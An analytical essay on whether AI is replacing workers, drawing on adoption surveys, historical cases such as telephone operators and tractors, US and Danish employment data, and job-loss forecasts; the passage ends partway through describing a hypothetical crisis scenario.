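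The other 95% therefore includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. On the report's figures, 75% of pilots failed for specialised tools and 20% for general chatbots.

Even these numbers are uncertain. They come from interviews rather than company accounts, and 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. If three organisations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. This sample was not random, because it included only organisations that agreed to be interviewed. The study also counted a project as a failure if it had not yet markedly affected productivity or profit, even if it did so later.

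The cost of automation depends on whether 75% or 95% of attempts fail. The system from the first section costs $200,000 to install and saves $84 a task. If a quarter of attempts succeed and failures cost as much as successes, a firm spends $800,000 for each working system and needs about 9,500 tasks to recover the money. At a 5% success rate, it spends $4 million and needs about 48,000 tasks. Both figures are too high because firms usually abandon a pilot before paying for a full installation, but failed projects still raise the number of tasks needed to break even. The report is reasonable evidence that many firms had gained little from specialised AI tools by mid-2025, but it doesn't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 perform.

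### Do adoption rates miss how much firms use AI?

An adoption rate counts a firm with one ChatGPT subscription the same as a firm whose operations depend on AI agents. It can also change little while AI use grows rapidly. The Census rate rose by about five percentage points in the first ten months of 2026, while the world's token use was growing about tenfold a year.

Most measures suggest that the typical firm still uses AI lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to assist people with their tasks. Of the firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that most firms use AI either not very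 intensively or not at all.

Spending on AI is growing quickly from a low base. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, 74% more than the year before, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). The $3,470 is about 3% of what an average full-time worker costs, but it could still pay for a lot of work. If agents complete tasks for 3% of the human cost, as in the reanalysis of METR's data, $3,470 of computing could do about as much as one employee does in a year. Most firms are plainly getting much less than that, partly because much of the money goes on training and subscriptions that employees hardly use.

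It is less clear whether heavier use leads to fewer jobs. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those two factors, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report them. This fits the idea that AI saves labour only after a firm has reorganised around it.

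*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending records from more than 21,000 US firms that are Ramp customers. It reports that firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after adopting it, while light spenders saw no significant change. The heavy spenders were already growing faster than other firms, and many had venture capital funding, so they might have hired just as many people without AI.

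*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used monthly wage records to compare Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 with firms that did not. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further below its earlier path than employment at the non-adopters. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more. Executives surveyed about AI's effect on employment could easily miss this, because they would have to estimate how many people they would have hired without it.

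## How long did earlier machines take to replace workers?

ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and most firms that use AI still use it lightly. Earlier machines such as electric motors, automatic telephone exchanges and tractors also spread slowly, over decades, even though they all worked and some saved money early on. The causes of delay differed between machines, and not all of them apply to software.

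### Electric motors in factories

Factory owners could buy electricity from central power stations starting in the early 1880s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. The share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity started to grow quickly only then.

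In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with a big motor and keeping the shafts. This saved some fuel, but power was a small part of most factories' costs. The larger savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

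To get those savings, an owner often had to build a new factory, which was rarely worth the money while the old one still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run and an electric one $70,000, and the buildings and equipment for either cost another $40,000 a year. Someone starting a new business would choose electricity, because it costs $110,000 a year in total instead of $140,000. An owner who has already paid for a steam factory would spend $100,000 a year to keep running it or $110,000 to switch, and so would keep it until it wears out.

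Electric motors mostly replaced engines and shafts rather than people. US manufacturers employed roughly 10.7 million people in both 1919 and 1929, although they produced much more in 1929. Esposito and Zhang cite electrification as an especially visible case of a technology that worked long before it affected business and the labour market.

### Why automatic telephone exchanges took 90 years

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1910, nearly all operators were young women. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this work in 1889, and AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Machines connected calls for 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange closed in 1978.

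*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to study the reasons for the delay. The company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so a lack of money or suppliers doesn't explain it. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, the machines were no better than operators and saved little. By 1917 the machines were good enough that AT&T's engineers recommended them for large cities, where the engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

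AT&T also had to change nearly everything that depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only digits, so AT&T put letters beside the numbers. It also had to supply new handsets and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

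Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company in this position may automate nothing for years. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on call switching. Its cost is

1 − (*α*/2 × number of the two tasks automated) − *β* if both tasks use the same technology

where *α* is the saving from automating both tasks and *β* is the benefit of having them fit together. With *α* at 0.3 and *β* at 0.2, the results are:

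| What the company automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Call switching only | 0.85 |
| Everything | 0.50 |

Automating the switchboard alone would raise costs, because the new machine would clash with the old billing system. The company could cut costs by more than a third by automating everything, but it would have to pay for every change at once.

Once AT&T had solved these problems, the size of each market determined how soon it converted. The number of possible connections rises with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers already have more than a billion. If *Q* is the number of subscribers, *F* the cost of converting the exchange and *d* the saving per possible connection, conversion is worthwhile when

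*F* < *dQ*²/2

A town with a tenth of a city's subscribers would therefore save only a hundredth as much. The formula exaggerates the gap, since a small exchange was presumably cheaper to convert, but cities did convert in order of size:

| US cities, ranked by population in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

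Being a regulated monopoly might have made AT&T slow to cut costs, although regulators let it raise prices to recover this kind of investment. State-run telephone services were no faster. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same change between 1912 and 1991.

### What happened to the operators

Nationally, automation was so gradual that the number of telephone operators kept rising at first. The industry employed about 135,000 in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000, still more than when AT&T began automating.

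Within any one town, the change from telephone operators to machines was abrupt. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes two to three years of preparation followed by a switch that took a few minutes. Technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected them to the machines, usually at midnight on a Saturday. The number of young women working as operators in the town then fell by 50% to 80%. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

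Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women from one census to the next to find out what became of them. Most changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace, so the researchers used family trees posted on a genealogy website. They compared operators in towns that changed over with operators elsewhere and with similar women in the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators whose town had changed over were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about seven points less likely to have any job. Former operators who were still working tended to be in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. In a US government survey of 78 displaced operators, the telephone company had taken back 18 by the end of the first year. Other employers had hired 33, many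 of them at lower pay after a period of unemployment. The remaining 27 were in neither group.

Younger women who entered the labour market after the changeover did better. Feigenbaum and Gross measured how the jobs held by white, US-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mainly hired from, changed in towns of up to 100,000 people:

| Occupation | Change in share of the group's jobs |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.5 percentage points |
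| Restaurant workers | +0.8 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 |

The share of these women who had a job did not measurably change. But the estimate is uncertain enough that its 95% confidence interval includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The youngest women also often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain the new jobs, since AT&T often raised its prices after a changeover and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. In the towns that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after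 the changeover.

### Tractors

US farmers had about a thousand tractors in 1910, some 920,000 in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over those 50 years they gave up most of their horses and mules, of which they had roughly 25 million in 1920. A tractor needs no new building and no agreement between departments, so the obstacles at AT&T can't explain why the switch took so long.

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue that farmers weren't slow to adopt tractors. Their model assumes that farmers use tractors as soon as it pays, with no delays for learning or finding credit. With the actual changes in wages, prices and tractor quality put in, tractors spread in the model about as gradually as they did historically.

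Early tractors were heavy and unreliable, and many were useful for little besides ploughing. Manufacturers later added a shaft to power other equipment, designed tractors that could work between rows of growing crops, and fitted rubber tyres. Wages also affected how quickly farmers switched to tractors, because farming with horses took more labour. Farm wages were low for much of the 1920s and 1930s and rose sharply in the 1940s, when adoption was fastest.

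In an invented example, horses cost a farmer $300 a year and 1,000 hours of work, while a tractor costs $450 and 600 hours.

| Hourly wage | Yearly cost with horses | Yearly cost with a tractor | Yearly cost with a better tractor (400 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $550 | $600 | $550 |
| 37.5 cents | $675 | $675 | $600 |
| 50 cents | $800 | $750 | $650 |

At 25 cents an hour, the farmer is right to keep the horses. Either a higher wage or a better tractor would change that.

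The model shows that cost and quality could explain the delay, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The historian Sally Clarke has argued that many Midwestern farmers in the 1920s had enough land to make a tractor profitable but did not buy one because they feared debt when crop prices were unstable.

Farming employed about a third of US workers in 1910 and less than a tenth in 1960. Many people left farming for better-paid factory work, especially during and after the Second World War, so tractors partly replaced people who were leaving anyway. The change was much harsher in the cotton-growing South in the 1930s, when other jobs were scarce. The government was paying landowners there to plant less, and they bought tractors and evicted their tenants.

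### Cash machines and bank tellers

US banks began installing cash machines in 1969. The machines were cheaper than tellers for simple transactions. A widely quoted 1990s estimate by the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton put the cost of a transaction at $1.07 with a teller and 27 cents at a machine. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, when there were about 400,000 machines.

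In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen explains why the number of bank tellers fell so little after banks installed ATMs. Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities. On those figures, the number of tellers in city branches fell by about 7%, instead of the 35% it would have fallen without the new branches. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

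Cash machines probably account for only part of the increase in bank branches. During the same period, state and federal governments were lifting restrictions on where banks could open them, so banks would have expanded anyway.

Tellers' numbers have since fallen by more than a third, to around 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks but left branches in place. Customers now do much of their banking on their phones, so they have much less reason to visit a branch, and banks have closed branches. Automation spared teller jobs for only the first 40 years, though economists often use tellers as an example of automation that did not destroy jobs.

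### Handloom weavers

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early versions worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. By 1833 it had around 100,000. The number of people weaving at home on handlooms kept growing into the 1820s, to roughly 240,000, then fell to fewer than 50,000 by 1850.

The weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. A cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 but only about six by the early 1830s. Power looms caused only part of the drop, since much of it came while the looms were still rare and many newcomers were crowding into the trade. Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for a minimum wage but didn't get one.

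Low pay probably also slowed the adoption of the machines, because a mill owner gained less by replacing a weaver who would work for six shillings. Workers can therefore stay cheaper than a machine for years by accepting less and less money. An unemployment rate would not have shown most of the damage, because the weavers were still working.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of US adults under 65 were using it in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The equivalent figures were about 20% for the personal computer, three years after the IBM PC's launch, and 30% for the internet. The difference is smaller at work, where the economists found in 2024 that generative AI was spreading about as fast as the personal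 computer had. Computers also cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free.

People can try a chatbot without it replacing any workers. Citadel Securities pointed out in February, using the same series of surveys, that the share of adults using AI for work every day had been surprisingly stable. It expects AI to follow an S-curve, as earlier technologies did, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and then a plateau. But we can't tell from the S-curve alone when each stage will come. If the rapid growth is just beginning, AI could still replace a lot of workers in the next five years.

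The causes of past delays are a better guide than the shape of the curve, and several are weaker for AI. AT&T had to build an exchange in each town, whereas an AI supplier can make a new model available to all its customers on the same day. Small firms may also not have to wait as long as small towns did. AT&T's savings grew with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange had to cost a quarter as much to be worthwhile in a town half the size. The savings from most office software grow in proportion to the work, so halving the cost of installation halves the amount of work a firm needs to justify it.

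If tractors spread slowly because of their cost and quality, AI could spread much faster. Tractors took decades to improve, while the lowest price for reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling about 13-fold each year.

The need to reorganise is harder to dismiss. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast telephone switching, which required reorganisation, with hybrid corn, which farmers adopted quickly because they could plant it without changing how they farmed. Some uses of AI, such as spotting fraudulent card payments, are similar to hybrid corn. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that others, such as drug discovery, have been adopted more slowly because they affect many other parts of the business. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* also uses the switchboard to explain why firms may be slow to adopt AI that looks profitable on paper.

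Unlike the automatic exchange, which could not understand a caller who asked for a number by name, an AI agent can read an emailed invoice or use software designed for people. A firm can therefore often automate one task without changing everything connected to it. In the AT&T model, this makes *β* smaller but not zero, because the firm still has to decide what the agent may approve and who is responsible for its mistakes.

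New firms can avoid much of the reorganising, just as a newcomer in 1900 could build an electric factory from scratch. They can also come to employ a large share of workers within a generation. By 1998, US firms that had entered the market since 1978 accounted for 42% of payroll employment, according to Esposito and Zhang.

How quickly a technology spreads makes a large difference to how many people are out of work at once. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the labour market, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. When the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These results depend on the assumption that firms need time to expand production after their costs fall, but the mechanism fits the telephone case. AT&T converted towns years apart, so a displaced operator could move to a town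 that still used switchboards, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators did become more likely to move away. If a supplier releases an AI model that can replace the people doing a job, firms in every town get it at the same time.

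## Do employment records show that AI is replacing workers?

The United States did not have mass unemployment in late 2026. The unemployment rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in November, to 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports 6.9 million unemployed people.

The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force has shrunk by a million over the past year. If all of those people were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%, though many of them presumably retired or left the country. One economist whom Rainey quotes thinks employers simply can't find enough workers. Investment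 in AI has also helped to create some jobs, including in manufacturing, which added 13,000 in November.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines 11 occupations in Denmark that are highly exposed to AI. In records through December 2024, these occupations accounted for a steady 20% of the country's working hours and pay, both before and after chatbots arrived.

### Exposed occupations as a whole

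National employment totals reflect interest rates, retirement and many other factors besides AI, so researchers usually compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no link between exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was widely used. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which covers the same analysis, describes the labor market as broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later Yale analysis found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

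More recent payroll records show the same pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

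### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

These comparisons can't show whether the employers that cut jobs were the ones using AI. The Danish study can, because it links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers in the same occupation who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

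Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT was released. After the release, pay and hours changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so their employers still paid for the same hours.

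Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours relative to others. The share of early-career workers did fall in several of the exposed occupations, by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8%. But the estimates rule out that adopting chatbots reduced a workplace's share by more than a third of a point, and only 43% of workplaces encouraged their use. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

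That limit applies only to AI's effect on workplaces that adopt it. If a firm stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, the study counts it as a non-adopter. The records also end before many employers moved from chatbots to agents. Bonin and colleagues followed Danish firms for another year and found the 11% relative fall in adopters' employment described in the section on surveys, so the Danish evidence is now mixed.

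### Young workers in the United States

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from data on people at the start of their careers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

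The decline was steepest in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude. Where this kind of use was one standard deviation higher, young people's employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. The link was weaker for older workers. Using Claude as an assistant had no such link to young people's employment growth.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies showing weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both the US and the UK. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found slower junior hiring at US firms that had adopted AI, but they identified those firms from job advertisements, which may be a poor guide to which firms use it.

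Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say they cannot tell from their data how much of the gap AI caused. Several other explanations are possible.

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates were a poor explanation for a decline in employment that mainly affected young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. In the August version of their study, adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected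 office work.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but leaving them out makes the gap only slightly smaller. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result.

Young people may be harder to train remotely, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the ADP data.

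Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, part of the decline was not caused by AI. But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Occupations exposed to AI that employ few graduates declined too, which education can't easily explain.

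### Did the decline start too early?

The timing of the decline is harder to explain by AI. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking around mid-2020. It was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since fallen another 17 points. The first fall took about 28 months and the second 43, so the decline was slightly faster before ChatGPT's release than after it.

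Generative AI can't have started this decline, and it probably had little effect in 2023, when few firms used it. But it could explain why the decline continued after the pandemic gains had disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if exposed jobs had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) tested whether the pattern was unusual by looking for it after earlier recessions. They used official records from 21 states to compare 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds, both in industries now highly exposed to AI and in all others.

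| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares exposed industries with others for each age group, then compares the two age groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed industries had about as large a relative fall after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before generative AI existed, so the recent fall alone is weak evidence of AI's effect. However, the US has not had a comparable recession since 2022, and the recent fall is outside the usual range for periods without one. Older workers' employment in the exposed industries also appears to have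 held up this time, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Do other records show the same gap?

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. ADP's sample contains few small firms, and some young people may have found exposed jobs with employers outside the sample. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which explains part of the difference.

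In the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, Meng and Chen found almost no gap until mid-2025. Between then and September 2026, young workers in exposed occupations fell about 12% behind, after allowing for the change among older workers. But when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the estimate shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

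Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey in their March 2026 study. According to Meng and Chen, that study also found fewer people moving from joblessness into exposed jobs. The Anthropic measure of exposure counts only tasks that people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks Claude does outright and half weight to tasks it assists with. When Meng and Chen applied this measure to the latest household data, young workers' relative loss was about 7%, with a margin of error that included no loss.

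### Are firms hiring less or dismissing more?

Since 2022, young workers at the ADP firms have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, in both exposed and other occupations. The gap between the two groups comes from hiring, which fits what companies told Anthropic's interviewers and how Klarna shrank. Other data are less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

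The split between weaker hiring and departures also depends on how researchers count short jobs. Someone who starts in January and leaves in February counts as both a hire and a departure but doesn't change employment at the end of March. If such jobs are included, weaker hiring accounts for about 19% of the young workers' relative loss in Meng and Chen's state data, and departures account for the rest. If they are left out, hiring accounts for 62%.

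The difference matters because dismissed workers usually show up in the unemployment figures, while graduates whom no firm hires often don't.

### Freelancers

If hiring and dismissal costs are delaying AI's effect on ordinary jobs, the effect should appear sooner among freelancers. A client who switches to AI can stop offering contracts without dismissing anyone. The work also comes as separate projects, so freelancers lack the protection that employees get from doing many tasks in one job.

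Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts on the online marketplace Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to use each freelancer's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would get, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. In the work most exposed to AI, the importance of skills, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's release, relative to work with no exposure. The importance of price rose by about 1.1%.

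Both changes grew over time. Freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage, and clients shifted towards cheaper freelancers. One explanation is that AI narrows the quality gap between experts' and beginners' work, so clients have less reason to pay for expertise. If so, AI can hurt skilled workers even when clients still hire a person.

The study measures what clients reward, not how much work disappeared. It also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026, who may include many of those who lost the most work. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier studies that measured the amount of work. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both jobs and earnings after AI tools came out, and that the best freelancers lost more. Demirci and colleagues found that clients posted fewer jobs that AI could easily do. AI therefore seems to have reduced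 demand for some human work where switching is easy, as the argument about hiring costs predicts.

### What could the statistics detect?

A large job loss in one occupation may barely change the national unemployment rate. Suppose AI eliminates 200,000 jobs in an occupation that employs a million people. The US labour force is about 172.5 million, so November's rate would be about 0.12 percentage points higher if all 200,000 workers were unemployed and looking for work.

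| What happens to the 200,000 people | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| All look for work and none find it | 4.12% |
| Half find other jobs and half keep looking | 4.06% |
| Half find other jobs, a quarter keep looking and a quarter stop looking | 4.03% |
| All stop looking | 4.00% |

Losing a fifth of the occupation's jobs raises the national unemployment rate by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. Spread over a year, the loss would average about 17,000 jobs a month, far fewer than the 57,000 removed by the latest revision to September's figures. The decline in call-centre employment is also easy to miss because it is small relative to national employment.

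The young workers' losses also have little effect on total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. If employment in that exposed group had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment in the sample would be only about 1.2% higher.

Studies of particular groups can detect smaller effects, but their precision varies widely:

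| Data and comparison | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, ages 22–25, most and least exposed fifths, to June 2026 | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| The same, adjusted for education | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| American Community Survey, the same comparison, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points | −5.5 to +1 |
| Current Population Survey, young workers' relative change, to June 2025 | −2% | −9% to +6% |
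| The same, July 2025 to September 2026 | −12% | −21% to −2% |

A result near zero can mean that AI has no effect, that its effect is too small for the data to show, or that the effect hasn't arrived yet. The Danish estimates are precise enough to show that chatbots had little or no effect on their users' average pay and hours by the end of 2024. The Current Population Survey is too imprecise to show the same for young Americans in exposed jobs. Its best estimate up to June 2025 was close to zero, but Meng and Chen calculate that the true gap would have to be about 11% for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

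Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between AI exposure and job creation or losses up to early 2026. This result fits both a delayed effect and no effect, since past data can't rule out an effect that hasn't happened yet. A prediction of delayed job losses can be tested only if it specifies when they should appear and in which jobs.

### The falling labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of businesses and property. The labour share has fallen in the United States in 2026, but this differs from a rise in unemployment because it can happen while everyone keeps their job. In Restrepo's model, for example, people keep working while nearly all the gains from growth go to the owners of computing.

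The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, according to Rainey, so real wages fell by about 0.7%. If hourly benefits also rose by 3%, business prices also rose by 3.7% and output per hour rose by 2%, a labour share of 52% would fall to about 50.6%.

AI could reduce workers' share of income by doing work that firms used to pay people for. But the share can also fall because wages lag behind prices for reasons unrelated to AI. The investment boom could also lower the share without AI replacing anyone, if it shifts income towards chipmakers and other companies with large profits and relatively few employees.

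Pay records offer little evidence so far that AI is holding down wages in the jobs it affects most. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on the pay of Danish chatbot users, and base pay at the ADP firms has followed a similar path in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of income in many highly exposed jobs, so some of the effect on pay could be missing from these records.

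## Could unemployment still rise quickly?

US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, so a rate of 4.0% in November 2026 is a poor guide to the rate in 2028. AI could cause a rapid rise without being free to use, but only if the costs of checking its work, installing it and reorganising around it fell quickly, or if employers cut jobs despite those costs.

### Amodei's forecast

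Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of rapid job loss. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030.

Amodei explained his reasoning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. As Tawil summarises it, earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with clear roles, such as loading materials or running the machine. AI has improved greatly in a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly losing its weaknesses. People who lose their jobs may therefore find few openings in their own field and struggle to enter another.

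He accepts that many firms will adopt AI slowly, which is why, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, his forecast covers entry-level jobs over several years rather than an immediate collapse. But he thinks slow adoption only postpones the problem. If established firms hesitate, he expects start-ups to help them use AI or to replace them.

His tone has changed more than once. In May 2026 he suggested that people might expand the part of their job that AI can't do. A month later he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He also called for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within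 Five Years* (Puri, 2026) was still reporting the five-year warning in late November.

Losing half of entry-level knowledge jobs would raise unemployment to the 10–20% in Amodei's 2025 forecast only under strong assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* classes 62% of US workers, or about 103 million people, as knowledge workers. If a fifth of them hold entry-level jobs and half of those jobs disappear, 10.3 million people would lose their jobs. Unemployment would then reach 10% if none of them found other work or stopped looking. Reaching 20% would take about 27.6 million more unemployed people than today, which is over a quarter of all knowledge workers. Job losses would have to spread well beyond the most junior jobs, or a recession would have to add to them.

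### The Citrini scenario

In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the losses do spread. The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote it in February 2026 as an imaginary memo from June 2028, when US unemployment stands at 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The crisis develops through a feedback loop:

1. AI improves, and firms lay off office workers to raise their profits.
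2. The firms spend part of the saving on more AI. One imaginary company goes from $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI to $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs fall even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so weak sales give it no reason to stop.
3. Laid-off workers spend less. Many take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down pay there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
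4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, and cut more staff to protect their profits.

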